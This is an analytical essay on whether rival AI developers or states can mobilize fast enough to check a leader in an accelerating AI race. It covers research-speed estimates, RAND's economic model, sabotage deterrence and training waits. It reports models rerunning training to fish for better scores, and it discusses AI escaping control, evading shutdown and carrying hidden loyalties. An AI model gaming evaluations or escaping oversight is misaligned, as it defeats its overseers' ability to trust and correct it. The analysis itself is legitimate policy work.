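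| Elasticity of substitution | Research speed with 10 times the labor | With 1,000 times the labor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.8× | 2.0× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 32× |
| 2 (substitutes) | 4.3× | 266× |

With an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited AI labor could at most double the speed of research. The leader in the example would need many more chips to reach four times normal speed, and getting them takes time and is hard to hide. With an elasticity of 2, the leader could pull far ahead using the chips it already has.

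Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute and labor came out as substitutes in their baseline model, but as complements in a second model that accounted for useful experiments getting bigger as the best AI models grow. Data from four companies apparently aren't enough to settle the question.

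*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* is more sceptical of a software-only takeoff. It estimates that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research output. If only labor grows, returns to research are then about a third as large, too low for progress to keep accelerating. The post proposes experiments to settle the dispute, such as giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing their discoveries. No leading developer seems to have run such an experiment.

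### What AI adds to research now

The best evidence on the current speed of AI progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is summarized in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks with access to internal data. On well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

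The public part of the evidence is an index that combines many tests. Scores on it had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly.

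Doubling the overall rate of progress requires researchers to work much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) estimated how much faster in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.) Progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute, so if compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If experiments and labor matter equally, as in the middle row of the table above, labor has to rise by the square of that, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as research speeds up, so Cotra put the current figure at about ten times. Anthropic's staff had informally estimated 12.

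Results from direct tests of AI research look much less impressive. In Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a new training technique. They compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen, in which an AI learns from its own mistakes. Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after adjusting for its slower training. Fable 5's did not improve performance.

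Both models also reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". People would have to check all of the models' work, which reduces the time the models save. Two newer models that had probably seen the human method during training still failed to match it, so models had trouble both coming up with ideas and carrying them out.

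Other tests show a similar split between engineering and judgment. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes giving agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering in six days, but the papers' original authors rejected the results. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's estimates of the length of tasks models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a human. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that progress on checkable tasks is still exponential. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

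These results are compatible with a large speedup at Anthropic, because its researchers can choose the questions and have AI program, debug and run the experiments. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticized the company for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. Followers therefore can't infer from the models' poor judgment that this acceleration has not begun.

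At twice normal speed, the gap in the worked example grows by only one month per month, so a 24-month lead would take two years to build, long enough for many followers to mobilize. But the speed is unlikely to stay constant. Cotra warned that simply extrapolating the acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a slower extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and nearly fully automates it by the end of that year. Both extrapolations could easily be too fast if judgment improves slowly. On the other hand, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

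If AI research keeps speeding up, the same delay puts a follower further behind the later it happens. Suppose the leader's research starts at normal speed and doubles its speed every three months, while the follower's stays at normal speed. After six months, the leader has made 13 months of progress, measured at normal speed, and is seven months ahead. After twelve months, it has made 65 months of progress and is 53 ahead. Mobilizing in the first half of the year would be an inexpensive way to guard against falling that far behind, while a follower that took the whole year would probably be too late.

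### The lag between models, and the models nobody sees

Leading and following models have recently been only months apart. Epoch AI estimated around the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. The lag among rich American companies can be shorter. Meta's September model, for example, matched the best score from a month earlier on Artificial Analysis' index. The harder October index is too new to measure lags in months.

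If a follower starts behind, its total gap is its initial lag plus the gap that opens while it mobilizes. With a seven-month lag, the follower in the worked example that takes six months to mobilize ends up 7 + 18 = 25 months of normal progress behind, just over the assumed limit of 24. If it mobilized in one month, it would end up ten months behind.

These comparisons use released models, and developers often have better ones that they haven't released. Suppose the leader uses each new model internally for three months before selling it. If its research runs at four times the normal speed, it makes 12 months of normal progress in that time instead of three. A rival that matches the released model would then appear level in public rankings but be a year of normal progress behind.

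Something similar may already be happening on a smaller scale. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with steady progress apart from a single jump when it introduced the Mythos model. The acceleration becomes clear only when the chart includes internal models. A company that expects AI to speed up its research has an obvious reason to hide how it does so, and Anthropic described its redactions to the METR assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

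Time spent noticing the race counts against the follower as much as time spent mobilizing. In the worked example with equal starting weights, a follower that mobilizes in six months finishes within the eight-month limit. If it first needs three months to realize what the leader is doing, it takes nine months in total, by which time the gap is 27 and it is too late.

Delays of that length are realistic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 15 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR published that judgment on November 5, almost four months later. Anthropic itself gave some warning by stating in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. To mobilize in time, a follower may have to act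 on hints like these and risk buying many chips that it turns out not to need.

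## RAND's model of a leader and a follower

A leader can also pull ahead by earning more than its rivals. It can spend its income from AI on chips to run more AI, so an early lead might grow even if followers copy the technology. Sytsma (2026) modeled this for the research institute RAND in *Decisive Economic Advantage*. The model simulates two economies, a leader and a follower, over 20 years and calculates whether the gap between them closes or widens.

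Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as an early lead that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer realistically restore the balance in time to matter. This differs from Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, which is the ability to dominate the world. A country could have a decisive economic advantage and still be unable or unwilling to coerce anyone, and Sytsma leaves open whether wealth would turn into military or political power.

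### Three gaps that feed each other

The model has a technology gap *x* (how good each side's AI is), a deployment gap *z* (how much AI each side has at work) and a hardware gap *h*. Each is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's amount to the follower's. Zero means equality, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. OpenAI's 2.8-fold lead over SpaceXAI in chips would be a hardware gap of 1.03.

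The gaps change each year as follows, where *y* is the gap in income per person:

d*x*/d*t* = φ + λ₁*x* + β × min(*z*, *h*)

d*z*/d*t* = ξ + ρ*x* + λ₂*z* − τ × max(*z* − *h*, 0)

d*h*/d*t* = ψ + μ*y* + λ₃*h*

| Term | Meaning | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |
| λ₁ | Effect of the technology gap on its own growth: negative if copying closes it, positive if better AI speeds up the leader's research | −0.30 to 0.50 |
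| λ₂ | How fast the follower catches up in deployment | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λ₃ | How fast the follower catches up in hardware | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much the leader learns from running more AI | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology increases deployment | 0 to 1 |
| τ | How strongly a shortage of chips holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | How much extra income adds to hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

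The technology equation uses the smaller of *z* and *h* because a developer learns only from AI that it has the chips to run. In the deployment equation, the last term applies only when the leader's advantage in planned deployment exceeds its advantage in chips.

Sytsma assumes AI can do any job a person can, so deployed AI adds directly to the workforce. If investment in factories and other ordinary capital responds at once, the income gap is *y* = *x* + *z*, or *x* + *h* when chips limit deployment. If investment responds slowly, the full income gap takes years to appear.

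Suppose chips limit deployment and the leader has twice the follower's hardware and technology that is twice as good. Both gaps are 0.69, so the income gap is 1.39 and the leader is four times as rich. With μ = 0.1 and λ₃ = −0.15, the hardware gap changes by

0.1 × 1.39 − 0.15 × 0.69 ≈ +0.035 a year,

and the leader's twofold hardware lead grows to about 2.07 after a year. If μ is 0.05, the lead shrinks to about 1.93. In either case the extra hardware also improves the leader's technology through β, which raises its income again. Sytsma calls this loop a hardware moat.

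When copying closes the technology gap on its own (λ₁ is negative), the loop makes the lead grow without limit if

βμ > λ₁ × (λ₃ + μ).

The left side is the strength of the loop, and the right side is how strongly the follower catches up. With λ₁ and λ₃ both at −0.15 and μ at 0.05, the right side is 0.015, so the lead runs away if β is above 0.3. If chips are plentiful, a different loop can also make the lead run away. Running more AI improves the technology, which leads to more deployment. This "development flywheel" runs away if βρ > λ₁λ₂.

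### What the simulations found

Most of these numbers are unknown, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with random values from a range for each, half with fast investment and half with slow. The range for λ₃ comes from construction times for data centers and chip plants, and the range for λ₂ from how quickly people adopted smartphones, but β and ρ have no precedent. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then faded. A technology head start of 0.5 makes the leader's AI about 65% better after one year, and the maximum of 1 makes it about seven times better after two.

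| Length of head start | Gap closes, fast investment | Hundredfold income gap, fast investment | Gap closes, slow investment | Hundredfold income gap, slow investment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 20.4% | 45.8% | 23.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 52.8% | 22.2% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 56.6% | 20.0% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 62.0% | 20.2% | 58.4% |

The gap closed in about a fifth of the runs, however long the head start was, because in the model's equations the random values determine whether the gap closes or widens, and the head start sets only its initial size. A longer head start therefore produced more extreme gaps. Slow investment mostly delayed the result.

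Sytsma counts an outcome as extreme if the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's within 20 years. A leader that far ahead could spend 10% of one year's income on hardware and match ten years of the follower's total income. Of the 2,024 runs that reached this gap, 1,942 (96%) had a positive λ₁, meaning that AI progress accelerated itself. Another 80 reached it through the hardware moat, and only two through the development flywheel, because growing deployment soon runs into a shortage of chips. In a shorter summary, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives a median time to reach the gap of about 10 years with self-acceleration and 14.5 years without it. The fastest runs took about three years.

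Sytsma then tested two policies that begin when the leader is five times as rich as the follower. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's chips and slows its research and deployment. "Ecosystem containment" limits how widely the leader can sell and use its AI, for example through technical standards and purchasing rules in other countries.

| Policy | Hundredfold gap prevented, with self-acceleration | Hundredfold gap prevented, without it |
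| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Where AI progress accelerated itself and strong denial failed to prevent the hundredfold gap, it delayed it by an average of only 1.3 years.

### How much depends on one range

The results depend heavily on λ₁. Sytsma drew it uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5% of the draws (0.50 ÷ 0.80) are positive, which means self-acceleration. All of those runs diverge, whatever the other values are. The finding that four-fifths of runs diverge therefore comes mostly from this choice of range. Among the roughly 1,500 runs without self-acceleration, the gap closed in about 56%.

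The 96% figure should also be read against that 62.5%, but comparing the two groups of runs is more informative. About 78% of the runs with self-acceleration reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of those without it. Self-acceleration therefore has a large effect in this model, but the model can't be used to estimate how likely it is. If only a tenth of the draws had included it and the two rates had stayed the same, about 13% of all runs would have reached a hundredfold gap, instead of half.

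Some evidence supports self-acceleration. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite estimates of the returns to research between 1.2 and 1.9, though they call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. Any value above 1 means that fully automated research would speed up. But λ₁ describes the gap between two economies, and if both automate their research, both can accelerate without the time gap between them growing.

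Sytsma calculated the upper limit of 0.50 for a case in which only the leader has automated AI research. Software progress adds about 1.4 a year on the logarithmic scale, and automation makes it four times as fast. Half of this progress is assumed to matter for the quality of technology, and a quarter of the leader's extra speed to survive copying:

0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53.

This seems to be a fixed amount added to the gap each year, which would belong in φ. Using it as λ₁ multiplies it by the existing gap, so a small lead grows more slowly than the calculation implies and a large lead grows much faster.

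At the other end of the range, the model may make copying too slow. Even with λ₁ at −0.30, the technology gap takes 2.3 years to halve. AI models have recently stayed much closer together than that might suggest. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in early 2026, and that Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023. CAISI (2026), a US government testing center, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind.

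A lag isn't the same as a rate of copying, because followers also do their own research. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) separates the two in another model of a leader and a follower, in which copying closes 10.6% of the gap each month. That rate would halve the gap in about six and a half months and is equivalent to a λ₁ of about −1.28. In the hardware example above, the lead would then run away only if β exceeded 2.5, which is far outside Sytsma's range.

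Gan chose that rate to fit a scenario rather than measuring it. The technology gap in the RAND model also covers how productive AI is across a whole economy, which can lag behind installation. Hospitals that installed DeepSeek within weeks still hadn't taught their doctors to use it a year later. The true rate is probably somewhere between the two models' rates. But if it is much higher than 30% a year, the hardware moat is a smaller danger than the simulations suggest.

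The equations also have no upper limit. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that leading models and much cheaper ones approach the same limit on any bounded measure of performance, so heavy investment eventually gains the leader little on that measure. Sytsma acknowledges that if followers caught up faster as the gap grew, the gap in the model would become very large but eventually stop growing.

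### Many diverging runs end nearly level

About 28% of the runs diverged without reaching a hundredfold gap. In these runs, the leader was on average only about 1.3 times as rich as the follower after 20 years. Sytsma counts them as decisive economic advantages because the gap is still growing. But a follower with about three-quarters of the leader's income has plenty of ways to respond, so these runs don't meet the definition's requirement that nothing the follower can realistically do would restore the balance. The runs that reached a hundredfold gap, about half of the total, are a better count of decisive outcomes under these assumptions.

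The results on denial need similar care. The 92.8% figure comes from only about 80 runs. The 11.5% partly reflects how weak the policy is, because even strong denial lowers the leader's λ₁ by just 0.06, for example from 0.30 to 0.24. A ban on large training runs would presumably have a much larger effect, if anyone could enforce it.

### A follower that mobilizes

Both policies in the RAND simulations hold back the leader. Sytsma did not test a crash program in which the follower rapidly builds up its own capacity, but the equations could represent one. If a follower tripled its chips in a year while the leader's stayed constant, the hardware gap would fall by 1.1. At the end of 2025, a drop of that size would have put SpaceXAI slightly ahead of OpenAI.

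In the model, wartime mobilization can only widen the gap. The upper limit of μ represents spending 10% of national income a year on AI infrastructure. Because μ multiplies the gap in income, the richer side always gains more hardware from it. In the model, a poorer country can't compensate by spending a larger share of its income or by being more efficient. Greater efficiency is mainly how the Soviet Union built more tanks than Germany in 1942.

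Gan's model includes the follower's own research and compute. A follower that starts six months behind takes 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped, because copying slows as the gap closes and the follower's own research is slow. If the follower has as much compute as the leader, it takes 4.4 months. A real leader probably wouldn't stop, but the comparison suggests that a follower's own chips greatly affect how fast it can catch up.

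The RAND model also has only two sides, so it leaves out alliances. A leader five times as rich as each of five followers is only as rich as all of them together. Pooling resources is difficult, but leaving it out may make a follower's position look worse than it is. A leader could also recruit allies, which would work against the followers.

### When acting early helps

Sytsma concludes that the timing of a policy may matter more than its strength, and that weak early action does better than strong late action. The simulations support this most strongly when AI progress accelerates itself. In those cases, strong denial prevented a hundredfold gap about a quarter of the time if it began early, but only 11.5% of the time if it began at a fivefold income gap. Without self-acceleration, strong denial worked about equally well over a range of early starting points. At a fivefold gap, strong denial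 succeeded three times as often as weak denial, so a strong policy could still work even if it began late.

The case for early mobilization is simpler and doesn't depend on the disputed values. Suppose the leader spends 3% of its income on AI hardware and the follower wants to buy the same amount. The follower has to spend 6% of its income if the leader is twice as rich, 15% if it is five times as rich, and 30% if it is ten times as rich. The Soviet Union devoted 61% of its income to defense in 1942, so even 30% is possible in an emergency. If the leader is a hundred times as rich, the follower would need three times its income.

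If AI progress accelerates itself, the technology gap keeps growing even when the follower matches the leader's hardware. In Sytsma's first equation, the follower can stop the gap from growing only by running more AI than the leader and learning more from it. With λ₁ at 0.1 and β at 0.5, the follower must run about 5% more AI than the leader if the leader's technology is 28% better, and 22% more if it is 2.7 times better. With λ₁ at 0.5 and the leader's technology 2.7 times better, the follower would need to run 2.7 times as much AI as the leader.

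A fivefold income gap is a late signal. Sytsma recommends watching how fast the leader deploys AI, how much it invests in hardware, and how much its AI models improve with use, because these would show a widening gap before national income did. However, the RAND model describes changes over years, and even its fastest runs took about three years to reach a hundredfold gap. It is of little use for a takeoff lasting months, in which a follower could fall too far behind before the leader had earned much from its AI.

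## Whether the ability to mobilize restrains a leader

A follower that mobilizes in time restrains the leader only if it can stop what the leader is trying to do, or if the leader expects to be stopped and holds back. For a multipolar check to work, a follower has to notice the danger, decide to act, convert its resources into usable AI, keep that AI running while the leader interferes, and then prevent the leader from achieving its aim.

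A check can be unreliable even when every step looks fairly likely to work. If each of these five steps has an 80% chance of success and the chances are independent, the whole chain succeeds 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% of the time. With three independent followers, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to 1 − 0.67³ ≈ 70%. These numbers are invented, and real followers would often fail together, for instance by missing the same warning signs.

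### A seizure of power and an escaped AI

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a few officials in an AI company or a government could get sole access to superhuman skill in weapons development, planning, persuasion and hacking, then use it to gain power until they could stage a coup. A different danger is that an AI system escapes its developer's control, with nobody directing it. The five steps differ between the two cases.

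| Step | People seizing power | An AI system escaping control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | The plotters can hide their work inside an ordinary AI project | Even the developer may not know |
| Decide | Some followers may prefer to side with the leader | The AI threatens nearly everyone, so agreement should be easier |
| Convert | Followers need chips, staff and a good model | Followers may also fear running a model like the one that escaped |
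| Survive | The leader can cut off supplies or attack | The AI may already be inside the followers' systems |
| Deny | Keep armed forces and essential services out of the plotters' control | Find the AI's copies and keep it from getting more chips |

Followers may find it hard to decide to mobilize. In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller suggests that China's leaders might be content to let American companies be the first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a broad range of tasks at least as well as people. China would then copy the AGI and try to put it to better use. A follower with that plan has little reason to mobilize against the leader until very late.

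Foreign followers could also do little about a coup inside the leading country. Domestic rivals would matter more, which is one reason to follow Davidson and colleagues' advice that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. If a ministry already runs two companies' models, the second is mobilized power, so nobody has to convert latent power during the crisis.

Switching off an escaped AI would be difficult. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concluded that American officials could not quickly and lawfully cut its electricity. They would first have to find the hardware, and backup power kept data centers running when the grid connection failed in two recent events. The AI's opponents would therefore probably need capable AI of their own to search networks for it and fix the software flaws it could use.

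### How much capacity defense takes

A defender can often protect itself with much less capacity than the attacker has. Suppose 100 copies of a model take a month to find the flaws in one computer system, and further searching finds nothing once those flaws are fixed. A leader with 100,000 copies can search 1,000 systems a month, and a follower with 5,000 copies can search 50. If the follower must protect only 50 systems, it can secure them all in a month with a twentieth of the leader's capacity. If it must protect 1,000, and a break-in at any one would be disastrous, it needs either as many copies as the leader or a 20-month head start. This example assumes the two models are equally good. If the leader's model can find flaws that the follower's can't, extra copies may not help the follower.

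Nuclear weapons make the imbalance greater. James Fearon, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that North Korea has 7% of the US population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. He doubts that AI could change this by finding and destroying every weapon of a well-prepared state, because such an attack would take thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse. If it took 1,000 independent steps and each worked 99.9% of the time, the whole attack would succeed only 37% of the time.

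In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) think a state with sole access to superintelligence might still undermine nuclear deterrence, because it could invent and field new weapons faster than anyone could respond. Fearon's argument seems stronger for a lead of months than for a lead of many years, since new weapons have to be built and tested. It also doesn't cover companies, states without nuclear weapons, or citizens facing a coup at home.

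How large an advantage a leader needs also depends on its aim. Mateusz, a researcher at Convergence Analysis, notes that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to get the governments it wanted. But in those wars it was trying to control how people governed themselves. A leader that only wanted to destroy a rival's data centers, or was willing to kill far more people, would need a smaller advantage.

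Some attacks favor the attacker so strongly that even parity would not provide enough protection. If AI let anyone design a deadly, highly infectious pathogen, Fearon expects that more than one of the world's eight billion people would try it. A second developer with equally good AI could help make vaccines, but it would also be a second possible source of the pathogen.

### If the leader moves first

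The leader can act before followers finish mobilizing, by outbidding them for chips or by persuading its government to block their supplies or attack their data centers. Mueller thinks a state that had developed AGI might be tempted to attack preventively to keep its advantage.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the AI race with a nuclear standoff, using a formula for when a first strike pays. Suppose the strike costs *I* and succeeds with probability π, and that the attacker suffers damage *D* from retaliation if it fails. The prize then has to be worth more than

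*V* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π.

If *I* is 1, π is 0.5 and *D* is 100, the prize must be worth more than 102. If the victim can't retaliate, *D* is zero and the prize only has to be worth more than 2. The paper argues that a follower in the AI race has no credible second strike, because a leader that controls AGI would dominate the follower in every domain.

That conclusion depends on assuming total dominance. A nuclear-armed follower could retaliate for the loss of its data centers with weapons it already has. Companies and smaller states have much more reason to worry, and they need capacity that is hard to disable. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making a country's AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, whoever reaches AGI first. A follower could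 make its industry more resilient by spreading inference over many sites, which reduces output only slightly, but it can do much less about losing its supply of new chips.

### Mobilizing during a crisis

Mobilization can make a crisis worse, much as Schelling feared that disarmed nuclear powers would race to rebuild their weapons. A leader may take a follower's sudden purchase of chips as preparation for an attack. Both sides may also skimp on safety and security. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage argues that competition already leads AI companies to do so, and that the consequences will get worse as the models improve.

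Sarah Kreps disagrees that speed is the main danger. She thinks states are more likely to miscalculate during a long period of uncertainty about their rivals' abilities, so a faster and more open race could be safer. This only works if leading developers become less secretive.

A follower can reduce the risk by choosing what to mobilize. Running more copies of a model it has already tested, to protect its own networks, is less dangerous than rushing to train a stronger one. Running more copies may be enough against a cyberattack. But if the leader is pulling ahead in research, the follower has to speed up its own research, which creates pressure to skip safety tests.

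### Copied models may share the leader's faults

A follower that steals or downloads the leader's weights also gets any hidden faults in them. If somebody had trained the model to be secretly loyal to the leader's chief executive, the copy would be loyal to that person too. If an AI system had escaped because it had bad goals, a second copy might share those goals and even help the first.

Imitating a model through distillation can pass on its faults too. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes subliminal learning. When two models start from the same weights and one learns from the other's outputs, it can pick up the other's preferences or misalignment, even after researchers remove every visible sign of them from the training data. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found that hidden traits transfer much more weakly between different models. A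 follower that trains its own model from scratch and then imitates the leader's outputs is therefore more independent of the leader than one that starts from the leader's weights.

Separately developed models also make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Forecasters' errors tend to be correlated anyway, because the same events surprise them all. If two forecasters answered 50% to every question, their errors would have a correlation of exactly 1.

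*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) is better evidence, because its measure adjusts for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. It found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among larger models and among models from the same company. Both studies tested answers to questions, and models that miss the same questions may still behave very differently when one of them tries to escape.

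Shared faults reduce the value of having several followers. In the example at the start of this section, three followers had a 70% chance of restraining the leader. If all three run the same stolen model and it fails for all of them at once, the chance falls back toward 33%. Copying is a smaller problem when people are the ones seizing power, because the follower then mainly needs a model that does what it is told. The exception is a model with a hidden loyalty. A follower can also search its copy for weaknesses that the leader's version shares.

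### Threatening sabotage instead

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then at Scale AI, proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence that doesn't require followers to match the leader. Under MAIM, a state that seemed about to gain overwhelming power through AI would hold back because its rivals threatened to sabotage the project. They would start with covert interference and escalate to cyberattacks and, as a last resort, strikes on data centers.

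Sabotage could be much quicker than building a rival fleet. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that MAIM works through preemption, so it doesn't need the assured retaliation that nuclear deterrence depends on. They propose that states threaten sabotage when AI starts doing AI research fully autonomously, and they cite projections that superintelligence would take months to years from that point. Large data centers are hard to hide or bury, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

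Wildeford and Delaney object in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that AI progress is gradual, so rivals won't know when to act. They also doubt that sabotage would stop a project for long, because the leader could rebuild its data centers or move training elsewhere. Sabotage might also start a war, since the United States said in 2018 that it might respond to a damaging enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

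Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without an exact red line. No rival has taken down the American power grid, although nobody knows which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), researchers raised a problem with exact limits: the more precisely a rule defines a threshold, the less closely it tracks the actual risk.

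The visibility problem is harder to answer. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that a regime of threatened sabotage is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can sabotage it. Attacks may reduce visibility, as the strikes on Iran did. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that projects may become so resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattack that only missiles would work, which would make the threat far more dangerous. So MAIM may delay a leader for a few years, but few followers could use it. A company can't lawfully sabotage its competitor, and a small state would risk a war it would lose.

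Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead of threats. These measures might need to be backed by some threat, but they would give both sides a reason to stop before anyone attacked.

### Measures that give followers more time

A government could mobilize faster by reserving compute in advance. It could pay a cloud company for the right to take over 100,000 chips in an emergency and let ordinary customers use them until then. Keeping the chips idle would cost about $4.6 billion a year at the price in the original SpaceX lease. If customers accepted the risk of interruption in return for a 20% discount, the reserve would cost about $0.9 billion a year. The chips would have to be in a country the government controls, with the follower's software already tested on them.

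A coalition could save time by agreeing in advance on who contributes and when to act, instead of arguing later. Rivals could make agreements too. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes using AI hardware to back up promises that a country's AI won't upset the balance of power or threaten another's nuclear deterrent. A state could rely on such guarantees without trusting its rival, but only if they covered most of the chips that matter.

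Disclosing internal models would help followers notice the danger. The follower in the earlier example needed three months to realize what the leader was doing and six more to mobilize, and the total of nine months was one month too long. With prompt disclosure, it would have finished in six. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, calls for outside evaluators with employee-like access inside AI companies, and Anthropic has begun working with some. These evaluators would have to report quickly to someone outside the company, but they could describe what a model can do without revealing how to build it. Publishing even that much might start the race that followers fear, or help a saboteur decide when to strike.

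Amodei also wants a law that would make developers wait before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that he recommended 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic adopted 14 days and may lengthen that period. The wait is meant to keep AI from improving itself out of control, but it would also give followers time.

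Suppose the leader's research runs at twice normal speed and a new model would raise it to four times, while the follower's research stays at normal speed. During a wait of *w* months the gap grows by one month per month, and afterward by three. After *T* months,

gap = *w* + 3 × (*T* − *w*).

| Wait | Gap after six months | Time until the gap reaches 24 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18 months | 8.0 months |
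| 14 days | 17.1 months | 8.3 months |
| 60 days | 14 months | 9.3 months |
| 90 days | 12 months | 10.0 months |

The follower that needs nine months would be in time if the wait were 60 days, but not if it were 14. Each day of waiting gives followers only about 16 extra hours, because the leader keeps working at twice normal speed during the wait. Waits for later models would give them more time.

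*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's wait covers only research meant to improve future models. The leader could still use the new model for anything else from the first day, so a wait gives no protection against an attack with a model that is already strong enough. Anthropic also postponed pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Competitors can use that time to catch up if they don't slow down too.

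On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. If a limit held, followers could reach the leader's level, although the leader would still have more chips. But the limit would rise over time, and followers would stay behind if they took longer to reach each level than the leader spent waiting there.

Who has to obey these rules matters as much as how long they last. Anthropic's voluntary wait applies only to models that advance the frontier. A law written the same way would slow the leader but let followers use their weaker models freely, which would help them catch up. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he wants to keep export controls on chips. His plan would therefore give American followers more time than Chinese ones, unless China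 found enough chips elsewhere.

A company that waits alone may lose its lead. In June, Anthropic acknowledged this risk for a full pause, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, and said that several well-resourced developers would have to agree on when to stop, when to resume and who would oversee them. A 14-day wait is short enough for one company to try alone, but if a competitor is close behind, the company could lose its lead during a 90-day wait to a developer that has made no commitment.
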